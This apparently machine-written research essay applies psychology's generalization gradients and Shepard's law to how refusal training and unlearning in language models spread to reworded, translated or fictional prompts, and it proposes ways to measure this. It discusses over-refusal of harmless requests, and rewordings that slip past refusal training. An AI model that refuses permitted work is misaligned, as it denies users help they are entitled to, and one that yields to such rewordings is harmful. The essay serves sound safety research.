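# How Far Suppressing a Language Model's Behavior Spreads to Related Inputs

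## Suppressed behavior and the generalization gradient

Large language models learn from enormous collections of writing, and some of what they learn is unwelcome to their developers, such as private details about people, long stretches of copyrighted books or instructions for doing harm. Developers therefore train the models further, sometimes to decline certain requests and sometimes to act as if they had never seen certain data. The word *suppression* covers both. Developers can train on only a limited list of examples, so the result depends on how far the effect spreads to inputs that are not on the list. Psychologists have long measured a similar spread in animals. They plot the strength of a learned response against how much a new stimulus differs from the one used in training, and they call the resulting curve a generalization gradient.

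Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse one request, and then tries five others:

- The trained request: "How do I pick the lock on my neighbor's front door?"
- A light rewording: "What's the best way to pick my neighbor's front-door lock?"
- A rewording with few words in common: "The people next door are away. How can I get in without a key?"
- A rewording as fiction: "Write a scene in which a burglar explains, step by step, how he opened the house next to his."
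- A translation: "Comment crocheter la serrure de la porte d'entrée de mon voisin ?"
- A harmless look-alike: "How do I pick a lock for my own front door?"

The developer wants the model to refuse four of the five inputs and answer the last, a question about shopping. The single training example does not determine which of them the model will now refuse. The look-alike shares most of its words with the trained request, while the French sentence shares none.

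### How developers suppress a behavior

Fine-tuning means continuing the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Each example pairs a prompt $x$ with the response $y$ that the developer wants. The training program works out how probable the model currently makes each token of $y$, shifts the model's parameters (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) so that those probabilities rise, and repeats this across the set. The quantity it minimizes is

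$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for the probability of the next token, given the prompt and the tokens already written.

The same parameters serve every prompt, so a change made for one prompt can alter the responses to others. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) approximate this effect for the first token of a response in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. Training on a prompt $x$ changes the probability of the same response to another prompt $x'$ roughly in proportion to the similarity between the two prompts, which they compute from how each prompt's output depends on the parameters. If the approximation holds, the effect on other prompts should follow some curve over this similarity. The similarity need not be one a person would recognize or track harm.

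Refusal training is fine-tuning on data that includes harmful prompts paired with refusals. Lu and colleagues mixed 20,000 ordinary pairs of instructions and responses with 1,000 harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal written by GPT-4o. Refusals made up just under 5 percent of the mixture, and two of the three models refused more than 90 percent of harmful test prompts after training. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared plain fine-tuning with two other ways to train refusal. One was training on chains of reasoning that justify a safety decision, and the other was preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses.

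Unlearning begins with a division of the data. The forget set holds what the model should lose, and the retain set holds what must survive. The cleanest method is to train a new model on the retain set alone, which *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) defines as exact unlearning. Doing that for every deletion would be ruinously expensive with a large model, so developers usually alter the model they have, minimizing a sum of two terms:

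$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget set}}\big[\ell_f(y \mid x;\theta)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain set}}\big[\ell(y \mid x;\theta)\big].$$

*Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) explains that the forget term raises the model's error on the forget set, while the retain term keeps it low on the retain set. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of the retain term. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the goal as a model that has lost the content of the forget set and kept everything else.

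Developers often cannot store or even obtain "all other content." *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes a common substitute. If the forget set concerns certain fictional authors, the retain set contains samples about other fictional authors and general text from Wikipedia. The samples about other fictional authors help limit forgetting during training, but only around the related content that developers thought to include.

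Refusal training and unlearning overlap. Targeted unlearning trains the model to give set refusals on the forget set, the data it is meant to forget. Methods that prescribe no response may also leave the knowledge in place. *SoK* (2025), an overview of the field, reports that gradient ascent, which reverses normal training to make the forget set less probable, often only hides the data, and that signs of the data in a prompt then cue the model to withhold it. This overlap is a good reason to ask how far suppression spreads to related inputs under both kinds of training.

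### Refusal rate and attack success rate

The refusal rate is the share of prompts in a test set that the model declines, and it depends on what counts as declining. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a program searches each answer for stock phrases such as "As an AI language model" and counts the answer as a refusal if it finds one. This takes little compute, but it misses refusals in unusual words, and a list of English phrases doesn't work on answers in French.

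The attack success rate is the share of attempts to draw out a forbidden behavior that a judge, either a person or a program, marks as successful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack as a harmful prompt transformed in some way, such as by adding a suffix or re-encoding the text. The simplest case is leaving the prompt unchanged. A model that responds to a harmful prompt with nonsense has neither refused nor given the attacker anything, so subtracting the refusal rate from one does not reliably give the attack success rate.

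Their main complaint is that one name covers several quantities. Some experimenters try each prompt once, while others sample many responses and keep the best. If a single try succeeds 5 percent of the time and the tries are independent, at least one of 50 will succeed about 92 percent of the time with the same model and prompt. A curve assembled from several studies, with rewordings from one and translations from another, could therefore have a slope that has nothing to do with distance from the trained examples.

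To measure unlearning, experimenters count how often the model still produces the targeted material. A model too damaged to write sensible text also stops producing that material, so it can look like a success. *Between Suppression and Collapse* (2026) therefore reports degraded output separately from suppression.

### What Guttman and Kalish measured

In 1956 Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish published one of the first generalization gradients for pigeons. *Chapter 4* of an online textbook of learning theory describes the design. Four groups of birds learned to peck a lit key for a reward, each group with a different key color (530, 550, 580 or 600 nanometers). Guttman and Kalish then showed the birds trained at 550 nm, a yellowish green, eleven colors one at a time and counted the pecks at each color in six minutes. The eleven were the trained color, five of longer wavelength and five of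 shorter. *Chapter 7* of the same textbook notes that experimenters usually run such tests without reward, but the animal may still begin to learn that the new stimuli are not rewarded.

The birds pecked most at the color they had trained on, and their pecking fell off smoothly and about equally as the wavelength moved away from it in either direction. *Experiments in Discrimination*, a later Scientific American article, states the rule that the rate of pecking declines in proportion to the difference in wavelength.

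The most informative features of such a curve are its height, width and slope. The height at any point is the amount of responding there, and the height at the trained stimulus shows how well the training worked. The width shows how far the response has spread, and the slope shows how sharply the animal distinguishes one stimulus from the next. Training alone can change the slope. *Chapter 7* describes an experiment in which Hearst and Koresko trained pigeons to peck at a disk with a vertical line on it and then tilted the line. After two sessions of training, the birds pecked about 50 percent more at the vertical line than at a horizontal one. After fourteen sessions, they pecked more than three times as much at the vertical line as at the horizontal one.

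A gradient can also be flat. Jenkins and Harrison rewarded one group of pigeons for pecking while a 1,000 Hz tone sounded, and these birds later pecked equally at every pitch from 300 to 3,500 Hz. A second group had also learned that pecking during a 950 Hz tone earned nothing, and its curve had the familiar tent shape. Testing only the trained tone would not have revealed this difference. Many unlearning experiments have had a similar limitation. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) points out that earlier work often trained on the entire forget set, and it holds part of the set back to test whether the forgetting carries over to those examples.

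Psychologists still use the method, now often with people. Lee, Wills and Schlegelmilch (2026), in *Is Generalization General?*, taught volunteers about two shades of gray, tested them on eight, and recorded the slope and the midpoint, where the curve crosses half of the response scale. For a language model, the midpoint would be the distance at which it refuses half the time. Gradients from two kinds of learning task had seemed to differ in shape, but the paper's first experiment showed that most of the difference came from how experimenters had asked the test questions.

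Guttman and Kalish trained their birds to respond, whereas suppression trains a model to withhold a response. The resulting curve is closer to an inhibitory gradient, which is the same curve upside down, with its lowest point at the trained stimulus. Plotting refusals instead of answers flips the curve back, so its peak is at the trained stimulus.

### Too narrow and too wide

*Olfactory Generalization in Detector Dogs* (Moser, Bizo and Brown, 2019) describes how dogs that search for drugs or explosives can err by generalizing a learned response too little or too much. A dog trained on pure cocaine must also respond to cocaine that contains impurities or comes from another manufacturer, and it will miss targets if it generalizes too little. In one study the paper cites, dogs trained on pure TNT failed to find real TNT from various sources. A dog that generalizes too much will give false alerts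 to snapdragon flowers, which give off the same main odor compound as cocaine.

Suppression of a model's behavior is too narrow when the unwanted behavior survives on related inputs, as when a model refuses the question about the neighbor's lock but answers it in French. *Between Suppression and Collapse* tests for this in unlearning with prompts beyond the direct ones in the forget set. Some of these prompts mask the names of people or groups in a narrative, and the names occasionally appear in the model's answer, in some cases more often after unlearning than before.

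Suppression spreads too far when it also affects harmless inputs. In refusal training this is called over-refusal, or false refusal, which *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) defines as the mistaken rejection of harmless queries because of overly cautious safety training. A common example is refusing "How to kill a python process," a question about stopping a computer program. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attributes over-refusal to training examples in which harmful requests also contain harmless wording, so the model learns to refuse in response to that wording too. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, training that raised the refusal rate above 90 percent for harmful prompts also raised it above 20 percent for harmless look-alikes. Unlearning also spreads, as in the case *SoK* gives of a model that learns to forget material about theft and loses material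 about bomb-making as well. Few developers would object to that loss, but the same process could as easily remove something useful.

Models that make different errors can have the same average on a mixed test set. In the invented example below, each of three models gets 100 prompts of each kind, and each entry is how many the model refuses.

| Kind of prompt | Right response | Model A | Model B | Model C |
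|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trained requests | refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Rewordings | refuse | 60 | 100 | 90 |
| Translations | refuse | 20 | 100 | 40 |
| Harmless look-alikes | answer | 0 | 90 | 45 |
| Unrelated harmless requests | answer | 0 | 30 | 5 |
| **Right responses overall** | | **76%** | **76%** | **76%** |

Model A's suppression is too narrow, and Model B's is too wide. Model C makes both errors, failing to refuse most of the translations and wrongly refusing nearly half of the look-alikes. Only the separate rows show this, because Model C refuses 56 percent of all the prompts, close to the 60 percent that a perfect model would refuse.

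The rows are still not a gradient, because each kind of prompt has no defined distance from the trained requests. Suppose the model treats the question about buying a lock as closer to the trained request than the French translation is. If the curve of refusal against distance only falls, and is high enough at the translation to produce a refusal, then the model will also refuse the lock question. More training of the same kind could raise or lower the whole curve, but it could not make the model refuse the translation and answer the lock question. The developer would have to change the curve's shape or change which prompts the model treats as close.

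No published study appears to have measured a full generalization gradient for refusal or unlearning in a language model. That would require training suppression at one known point, choosing test prompts at graded distances in advance, and measuring responses the same way at every distance. The existing evidence comes from research on animals and people and from separate research on language models, and the connection between the two is mostly untested. A curve drawn through refusals already counted would do little more than summarize them. A gradient would be useful if a developer could measure refusals on a few rewordings and predict from them how the model will respond to other prompts, such as those involving the French burglar and the hardware store customer, before testing them.

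## Measuring a gradient when the stimuli are sentences

Guttman and Kalish could measure the distance between two colors in nanometers, but there is no such unit for prompts. To plot refusals against distance from a trained prompt, researchers first have to choose a distance measure, and that choice affects both which prompts count as near and the shape of the curve.

Even wavelength is a flawed scale for measuring a gradient. Red and violet lie at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, but people find them more alike than either is to green, so a gradient measured from red would fall and then rise again as wavelength decreases. The psychologist Roger Shepard replaced wavelength with psychological distance, which he inferred from behavior.

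### Shepard's law

In *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world*, Shepard (1994) explains how he obtained this distance by multidimensional scaling. The method starts from a table of how strongly a response to each stimulus carries over to every other stimulus. A program then arranges the stimuli as points so that pairs with more generalization lie closer together, using as few dimensions as possible. When Shepard applied the method to people's judgments of 14 spectral colors, the points fell almost on a circle.

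He then plotted generalization against distance in the new space. Guttman and Kalish's pigeon data and the human color judgments both lay close to the same kind of curve:

$$g(d) = e^{-kd}.$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the trained stimulus, $g$ is the strength of the response relative to its strength at that stimulus, and $k$ sets how fast the response falls with distance. The response shrinks by the same proportion with each equal step, so if it halves at some distance, it falls to a quarter at twice that distance. Shepard proposed this relationship in 1987 as a universal law of generalization.

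Shepard also gave a reason to expect it. An animal that eats a berry and falls ill should avoid other berries of the same kind, but it doesn't know how much they vary. He represents the kind as a region of psychological space that includes the first berry and has an unknown size and location. The chance that a second berry is poisonous is the chance that a region containing the first berry also contains the second.

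In one dimension the region is an interval of some length $s$. Among all intervals of that length that contain the first berry, a share $1 - d/s$ also contain a berry at distance $d$, and none do once $d$ exceeds $s$. Averaging over the possible lengths, each with probability $p(s)$, gives

$$g(d) = \int_d^\infty p(s)\left(1 - \frac{d}{s}\right) ds.$$

For instance, if the length is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 4, generalization is 0.42 at distance 1, 0.17 at distance 2 and 0.08 at distance 3. The short intervals stop contributing first, so the average falls steeply and then more gently. Shepard found that this shape depends very little on the probabilities assigned to different sizes, and that the assumption containing the least information about size gives an exact exponential.

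The derivation also works for objects that differ in separate features instead of along a continuous scale. Distance is then the number of features that differ, weighted if necessary. This version may suit prompts better, since a prompt is either in French or not.

Other parts of the argument fit suppression less well. Shepard assumed natural selection had shaped psychological space so that natural kinds were not systematically stretched in any direction. A language model's internal space comes from training on text, and harmful requests need not form tidy regions in it. The simple derivation also covers only one example, whereas developers train on hundreds or thousands. Shepard and Kannappan, in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, used a small neural network and a row of 20 stimuli to simulate learning from successive examples. Training on stimulus 10 produced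 an exponential curve. Further training on stimulus 12 added a second peak, and withholding the reward at stimulus 9 then caused a sharp drop between 9 and 10.

For suppression trained on many prompts, then, it probably makes sense to measure distance from the nearest trained example. The law becomes a hypothesis about how suppression declines as prompts get farther from the training set, and harmless prompts in the training data could make that decline abrupt.

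### More than 600,000 judgments of pictures

Most early evidence for the law came from simple stimuli such as tones and patches of color. In *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023), Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues tested it on photographs, 120 each of animals, fruits and vegetables. They used 214,200 existing ratings of how similar two pictures were and collected 390,819 new judgments from 2,406 people. For the new judgments, participants learned that the animal in one picture had a fictitious enzyme and rated how likely the animal in another picture was to have it too.

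Marjieh and colleagues used multidimensional scaling to place the images in a four-dimensional space and fitted several curves. The exponential had the form $ae^{-bd} + c$, where $c$ is the floor the curve approaches at large distances. The table shows the share of the variation that the exponential and a straight line each explained, and the fitted floor for the enzyme question on a scale from 0 to 1.

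| Images | Similarity, exponential | Similarity, straight line | Enzyme, exponential | Enzyme, straight line | Enzyme, floor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Animals | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Fruits | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Vegetables | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The exponential fit better than the straight line in every case, but only by about 0.02 on the enzyme question, which is the closer match to generalization. Much of the unexplained variation was noise in the ratings. A quadratic curve with the same steep start and gentler tail fit nearly as well as the exponential in every category, so the experiment supports that general shape more firmly than the exact formula.

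The level at which generalization stops falling also matters. Under the pure law, it falls to zero, but participants still thought it fairly likely that two very different vegetables shared an enzyme. If suppression had a similar floor, the model would become slightly more reluctant to answer anything.

Nosofsky (1988) found a Gaussian relation, $e^{-kd^2}$, rather than an exponential one. It stays high close to the trained stimulus and then drops quickly. Frank (2018), in *Measurement invariance explains the universal law of generalization for psychological perception*, agrees that exceptions to the exponential often take this form. Chater and Vitányi (2003), in *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, suggest that Gaussian curves arise when subjects have trouble telling the stimuli apart, and that the exponential applies otherwise. A language model receives every token exactly,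 so on this account it should show the exponential, but that is speculation until someone measures it.

### Candidate distances between prompts

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. It takes little computing and anyone can reproduce it, but it orders the lock-picking prompts badly. The harmless question about the asker's own door is three word edits from the trained request. The light rewording, which asks for help with the same break-in, is nine edits away, and the French translation is eleven.

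Edits of the same size can also have very different effects on a model. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a typo can break a familiar word into several unrelated fragments. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, corrupted text at matched rates and found that replacing characters disturbed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as dropping words. When they fitted exponential curves to the performance of nine sentence-embedding models as corruption increased, the decay rates were 1.41 to 1.57 for dropped words and 5.68 to 8.70 for replaced characters. Counting changed tokens instead of changed characters partly solves this problem, but for the same amount of token change, removing an important word still altered a model's representation more than misspelling one.

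A sentence embedding is a list of numbers assigned to a text by a separate model trained to give similar texts similar lists. The usual distance between two embeddings is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. *RippleBench* (2025) plots accuracy against this kind of distance for models that have unlearned hazardous biology. The original model's accuracy stayed high at every distance. The unlearned models did badly near the target, and nearly all of them recovered further away, so the distance tracked the spread of unlearning. But accuracy differed sharply between the exact questions used as the target and their closest neighbors in the embedding, even when a neighbor tested the same topic in different words.

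Hidden states are the lists of numbers that a language model computes on the way from a prompt to an answer. They are a natural candidate for measuring distance between prompts because, unlike a sentence embedding, they come from the model under test. *PrivUn* (2026) offers some support for this choice. In its experiments on unlearning personal information, the effect spread to related data through shared internal representations rather than along explicit relationships such as social networks, so a distance based on who knows whom would have missed it. Lu and colleagues' measure, which compares how two prompts' outputs depend on the parameters, also comes from inside the model.

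Training can change these internal distances. In another simulation, Shepard and Kannappan taught their network ten responses in turn, always with the same boundary between rewarded and unrewarded stimuli. When they trained an eleventh response, its curve dropped more sharply at the old boundary, because the network had stretched its internal space there. Refusal training could do the same to the space between harmful and harmless prompts. Experimenters should therefore measure distances using hidden states from the model before suppression training, so that the training doesn't change the distance measure along with the behavior.

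Human ratings don't depend on any model, but they take people's time. A full map of 100 prompts needs roughly 10,000 comparisons, before any repetition to reduce noise. A gradient around one trained prompt needs far fewer, since raters only compare the other 99 with that one. The ratings also depend on the question raters are asked. In the experiment by Marjieh and colleagues, similarity ratings and enzyme ratings had a correlation of 0.71 for animals but only 0.36 for vegetables. Likewise, raters might order requests differently when asked whether two requests are similar than when asked whether answering both would do the same harm.

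In graded rewriting, the experimenter writes a series of prompts, each further from the original by a fixed rule, such as replacing two words, then four, then six. Work on over-refusal uses the same idea with harmless requests. The prompts are in order but not reliably spaced, because the second step may change the meaning much more than the first. The series can therefore show whether suppression declines, but it can't by itself support an estimate of $k$.

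Chater and Vitányi doubt that a point in an ordinary geometric space can represent a sentence or the plot of *Hamlet*, because so much depends on how the parts relate. "I picked my neighbor's lock" and "My neighbor picked my lock" use nearly the same words but reverse who picked whose lock. They propose measuring the distance between two items by the length of the shortest computer program that turns one into the other. By this measure, a photograph and its negative are almost identical, although nearly every pixel differs. They prove a version of Shepard's law for this measure, but no general procedure can find the shortest program, so the measure is of little use for ranking actual prompts.

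Of the practical ways to measure similarity between prompts, the best two to use together are the original model's hidden states and human ratings. The hidden states show which prompts the model represents as similar, and the ratings show which ones a developer would want it to treat as similar. Prompts that people rate as similar but the model represents as far apart are obvious places to look for suppression that is too narrow.

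### The circularity objection

Shepard inferred psychological distances from generalization and then used them to describe generalization. Chater and Vitányi note that this makes his law hard to test, since experimenters have only indirect access to psychological distance.

The procedure is less circular than it sounds. Multidimensional scaling in its usual form tries to match only the rank order of the pairs, and it has few numbers to adjust. For 120 images in four dimensions, it must fit 7,140 pairs with 480 coordinates. This doesn't guarantee an exponential curve, and Shepard maintained that the data, not the method, determined the curve's shape. The method does build in the downward slope, because it places stimuli further apart when they generalize less.

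Using the model's responses to set the distances between sentences would invalidate a study of suppression, because the slope of refusals against distance is one of the things the study is meant to measure. If an experimenter places the French translation far from the trained request because the model answered the translation, refusals will decline with distance however the model behaves.

The remedy is to get the distances from separate data. *Deep Vision Models Follow Shepard's Universal Law of Generalization*, by Carstensen, Favila and Frankland, did this for pictures by comparing distances in the internal representations of 24 vision models with existing human similarity ratings. The researchers averaged the pairs into 100 groups by distance and found that a Gaussian curve accounted for 85 percent of the variation, an exponential for 82 percent and a straight line for 68 percent. The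 human ratings therefore showed the expected kind of gradient, even though the distances did not come from them.

The vision models' distances also accounted for about 87 percent of the variation in distances inferred from behavior, whereas raw pixel differences accounted for 8 percent. The agreement was worst for very similar pictures. Two photographs of giraffes, for example, could be further apart in a vision model's space than people's judgments implied. If distances between prompts have the same defect, they will be least accurate for close rewordings, where a developer most needs accuracy.

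*Consistency Without Alignment* (Huynh, 2026), a study of how language models choose clues in a word game, applies a stricter rule. Huynh accepts numerical representations whose values come from human judgments and rejects those whose values come from text. Huynh also fixed the distance function before running any model and ran the analysis with both exponential and Gaussian curves.

Suppression studies can use representations learned from text, as long as the suppression results had no part in choosing them. A model has dozens of layers, each with its own hidden states, and an experimenter who tries them all and keeps the one with the smoothest curve reintroduces the circularity. The experimenter should choose the layer with one set of prompts and run the final test on a different set.

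### A normalized measure of suppression

The vertical axis needs as much care as the horizontal one. Suppose that before training a model answers a harmful request on 90 percent of tries in English and 40 percent in Swahili. After training, the figures are 9 percent and 20 percent. The drop is 81 points in English and 20 in Swahili, but the Swahili figure could never have fallen by more than 40. A fairer measure divides the drop by the largest drop possible for that prompt:

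$$S(x) = \frac{b(x) - a(x)}{b(x) - m(x)}.$$

For a test prompt $x$, $b$ is the rate of the unwanted behavior before suppression training, $a$ is the rate afterward, and $m$ is the lowest rate that full suppression could produce. In the example, $m$ is zero, so suppression is 0.90 in English and 0.50 in Swahili.

For a multiple-choice question with four options, $m$ is 0.25, because random guessing is right a quarter of the time. If accuracy falls from 65 to 45 percent, suppression is 0.50. A value above 1 would be a warning sign, because a model can consistently score below chance only if it still has information about the right answer and avoids it.

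The same formula works for harmless look-alikes if $b$ and $a$ are the rates of helpful answers. High values are then undesirable, but the results can go on the same graph. The measure becomes unreliable when $b$ is close to $m$. If the model answered a prompt on 5 percent of tries before training, the rate can fall by only a few points, and a drop of two points would count as suppression of 0.40. Experimenters should set a minimum starting rate in advance and drop prompts below it. They should also count nonsense answers separately.

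### A worked example

Imagine that suppression is 0.90 at the trained example and 0.45 on prompts at distance 0.2. With a starting height of 0.90, Shepard's law becomes

$$S(d) = 0.90\,e^{-kd}, \qquad k = \frac{\ln(0.90/0.45)}{0.2} \approx 3.5.$$

Suppression has halved over a distance of 0.2, so the law predicts that it will halve again over the next 0.2, to 0.225 at distance 0.4. The experimenter has not yet tested any prompts at that distance.

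Two measurements can't show that the law is right, because other curves also pass through them. The table compares the exponential with a Gaussian and with an exponential that levels off at 0.30.

| Distance | Exponential | Gaussian | Exponential with a floor of 0.30 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.225 | 0.06 | 0.34 |

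The curves differ most at a distance of 0.4, so it is a good place to test. Under the Gaussian, suppression has nearly vanished there, while under the third curve the model has lost about a third of its answers on prompts at that distance and almost as many on prompts much further away.

Sampling error makes the comparison less certain. If the model always answered before training and the experimenter collects 100 independent responses at distance 0.2, the 0.45 estimate has a standard error of about 0.05. That error alone means the exponential's prediction at distance 0.4 could be anywhere from roughly 0.18 to 0.28. This precision would usually be enough to rule out the Gaussian, but the curve with a floor would be harder to rule out.

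### A sound protocol

The experimenter should measure every test prompt before and after training, with the same sampling settings and the same judge. In *RippleBench*, for example, all the curves had small fluctuations at the same distances, whatever the unlearning method, because some test questions were harder than others. Someone who saw only the results after training could mistake those fluctuations for features of the gradient.

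Methods should be compared only once they suppress the trained examples equally well. *Humans display interindividual differences in the latent mechanisms underlying fear generalization behaviour* shows why with a model of human fear learning in which the response depends on both how strongly someone has learned and how quickly similarity decays. Someone who has learned nothing has a flat response curve whatever the decay rate, so a flat curve doesn't necessarily indicate wide generalization. Psychologists check for this. In *When time matters*, two groups had performed similarly at the end of training, so poor learning alone was unlikely to explain why one group later had a broader gradient.

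Suppose method A gives suppression of 0.90 on the trained examples and 0.45 at distance 0.2, while method B gives 0.60 and 0.36. Method A suppresses more at both points, but method B keeps a larger share of its effect at 0.2. If more training multiplied B's whole curve by a constant, B would reach 0.54 at distance 0.2 when its suppression on the trained examples reached 0.90. Training had this effect in Shepard and Kannappan's simulation, but the gradients of Hearst and Koresko's pigeons grew steeper with training, so scaling them this way would have given wrong predictions. It is safer to save copies of each model during training and compare the copies whose suppression on the trained examples is closest to 0.90.

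A target of 0.90 also leaves some room below the maximum score of 1.00. If two methods reach 1.00 on the trained examples and on every light rewording, the test can't show which has the stronger effect or where either begins to weaken. Stopping training earlier and including more distant prompts both help. Experimenters can also record the probability that the model assigns to a refusal, not just whether it refused.

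Test prompts should at first differ from the trained example in one respect at a time. If a model trained to refuse a plain English request answers it inside a French short story about a burglar, the cause could be the language or the fiction. An experimenter can separate the two by testing the plain request in French and the story in English. Unlearning experiments can make a similar comparison with questions written from the same source passage that ask about one fact in different formats.

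Combinations of dimensions come afterward. In Shepard's theory, distances add up when people perceive the dimensions separately. When people perceive them as a whole, the combined distance is the diagonal of a rectangle whose sides are the individual distances. If language and fiction each contribute 0.2, the combined distance is 0.4 in the first case and about 0.28 in the second. With the numbers from the worked example, predicted suppression for the French story would be 0.225 or 0.34, respectively.

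A single set of trained examples is not enough to characterize a method. *PreUnlearn* (2026) compares 100 forget sets and reports that damage to other knowledge declined with distance in all settings. But with the same model and unlearning method, the most damaging set had 2.15 times the impact of the least damaging one. Repeating the training on several sets shows how much of a gradient comes from the method and how much from the examples.

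Finally, the model's weights should stay frozen during testing so that the test inputs don't change them. Psychologists can't stop animals from learning during a test. In a 1966 experiment by Stevenson, described in Behaviorist Book Club's *Stimulus generalization*, pigeons learned to peck at light of 550 nm but not 574 nm, and then saw a series of colors without reward. The birds stopped pecking after the first part of the session when the series ran from 538 to 586 nm, but kept pecking throughout when it ran in the opposite direction. Spacing the colors 2 nm apart also gave flatter gradients than spacing them 6 nm apart.

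If a model's weights are frozen and each prompt starts a new conversation, the model can't learn from the test, so the order and spacing of the prompts can't affect its answers. An experimenter can therefore add prompts later wherever the curve looks interesting without changing the earlier measurements. Each prompt needs a new conversation because earlier questions and refusals in the same conversation become part of the input and can influence the next answer, even with frozen weights.

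## How learned inhibition spreads in animals and people

Counting refusals shows how often a model withholds an answer, but not why. Similarly, counting pecks doesn't show why a pigeon fails to peck a lit key. The bird may have lost its reason to peck, the key may be inhibiting the pecking, or the bird may have learned to do something else instead. Each explanation leads to a different prediction about how the bird will respond to another key.

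### Three reasons for not responding

Extinction is the weakening of a learned response when its reward stops. On the simplest account, the stimulus has only lost its excitation, meaning its power to produce the response. Young (1977) attributes this view to B. F. Skinner in *Conditioned Inhibition in an Operant Discrimination as A Function of Component Duration*. Active inhibition is the stronger claim that the stimulus now suppresses the response, so it would reduce a bird's pecking at a key even if something else encouraged it. The bird could also have learned a competing response, one it can't perform while pecking, such as turning away from the key.

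In a 1970 paper, Hearst, Besley and Farthing strictly defined an inhibitory stimulus as one that has acquired, through conditioning, the capacity to reduce responding below its level when the stimulus is absent. A bird's failure to peck an unrewarded key doesn't show inhibition, because the bird would also not peck a key that meant nothing to it. To test for inhibition, the experimenter needs some responding that the stimulus could reduce.

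A combined-cue test presents the stimulus together with another that reliably produces the response. An inhibitory stimulus should reduce the response, while one that has only lost its excitation should make little difference. In a retardation test, the experimenter starts rewarding responses to the stimulus, and inhibition should make the animal slow to learn. Psychologists often ask for both results because a distracting stimulus could reduce responding in the combined-cue test and an ignored one could slow learning in the retardation test, but neither should do both. A competing response could produce both results, so the experimenter also has to watch what the animal does.

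The psychologist Herbert Jenkins considered three rules that a well-trained bird might be following. It could peck only at the rewarded stimulus, peck at everything except the unrewarded one, or respond actively to each. Brown (1966) explains that the second rule fails for pigeons because they also refrain from pecking between trials and peck less when the rewarded stimulus changes. It is harder to determine whether the unrewarded stimulus has any active effect.

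A language model answers almost everything before suppression training, so the obvious guess is that it learns the rule that fails for pigeons, which is to refuse what is forbidden and answer everything else. If it instead learned to answer only what resembles permitted requests, it would refuse harmless prompts simply because they were unfamiliar. A developer could find out which rule the model learned by testing it on harmless prompts unlike anything in the training data.

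Refusal training most resembles a competing response. It raises the probability of a sentence such as "I can't help with that," and since the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, the forbidden answer becomes less likely even if the knowledge behind it is intact. Unlearning is meant to remove excitation but doesn't always do so. The models described in *SoK*, which withhold data when a prompt contains signs of it, look more like active inhibition, as does a model that scores below chance on multiple-choice questions about the forgotten material. Extinction in animals is rarely just a loss of excitation either, since an extinguished response can return outside the setting where it was extinguished, an effect called renewal.

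### Measuring an inhibitory gradient

Suppose a pigeon has learned that pecking is rewarded at 550 nm and not at 570 nm. Moving the test color from 570 to 590 nm takes it further from the unrewarded color, which should increase pecking, but also further from the rewarded color, which should decrease it. Because the two effects are mixed, we can't tell from the result how far inhibition has spread.

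To measure the spread of inhibition alone, experimenters vary the unrewarded stimulus along a dimension that the rewarded one lacks. If a plain green key signals reward and a vertical line on a green key signals none, tilting the line changes its distance only from the unrewarded stimulus, because a plain key has no tilt. Jenkins and Harrison (1962) used a pure tone to signal that pecking would earn nothing, and a rewarded stimulus with no pitch. The birds pecked least at the training tone and more as the pitch moved away from it in either direction, but this gradient was broad and shallow. In 1963 Honig and colleagues compared inhibitory gradients like this one with excitatory gradients, which form around a rewarded stimulus. *Peak Shift and Rules in Human Generalization* (Lee, Hayes and Lovibond, 2018) reports that the excitatory gradients were taller and narrower.

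The dip in such a curve doesn't prove active inhibition, because pecking would also be lowest at vertical if the vertical line had only lost its excitation and lines at similar tilts had lost some of theirs. The gradient shows where the suppression is centered and how far it spreads, but a combined-cue test is better evidence about its cause.

The amount of training affects how widely inhibition spreads. In a 1968 experiment, Farthing and Hearst gave different groups of pigeons between 1 and 16 training sessions. The inhibitory gradients became steeper with more training, so inhibition spread more widely after one session than after sixteen.

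### Alternating and massed training

Discrimination training alternates a rewarded stimulus with an unrewarded one. Massed extinction presents only the unrewarded stimulus until the animal stops responding. Both stop a bird from pecking at the vertical line. In *Factors Influencing Inhibitory Stimulus Control*, Weisman and Palmer (1969) tested whether they also produce the same gradient.

In the first experiment, some birds learned that pecks at a plain green key were rewarded and pecks at a vertical line on green were not. When later tested with the line at different tilts, these birds showed shallow U-shaped gradients. Birds that had massed extinction with the vertical line showed flat gradients. The second experiment began by rewarding pecks at lines of many tilts, to give the birds a reason to peck at all of them. Discrimination training then produced a steep dip at vertical, while the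 gradients after massed extinction still tended to be flat.

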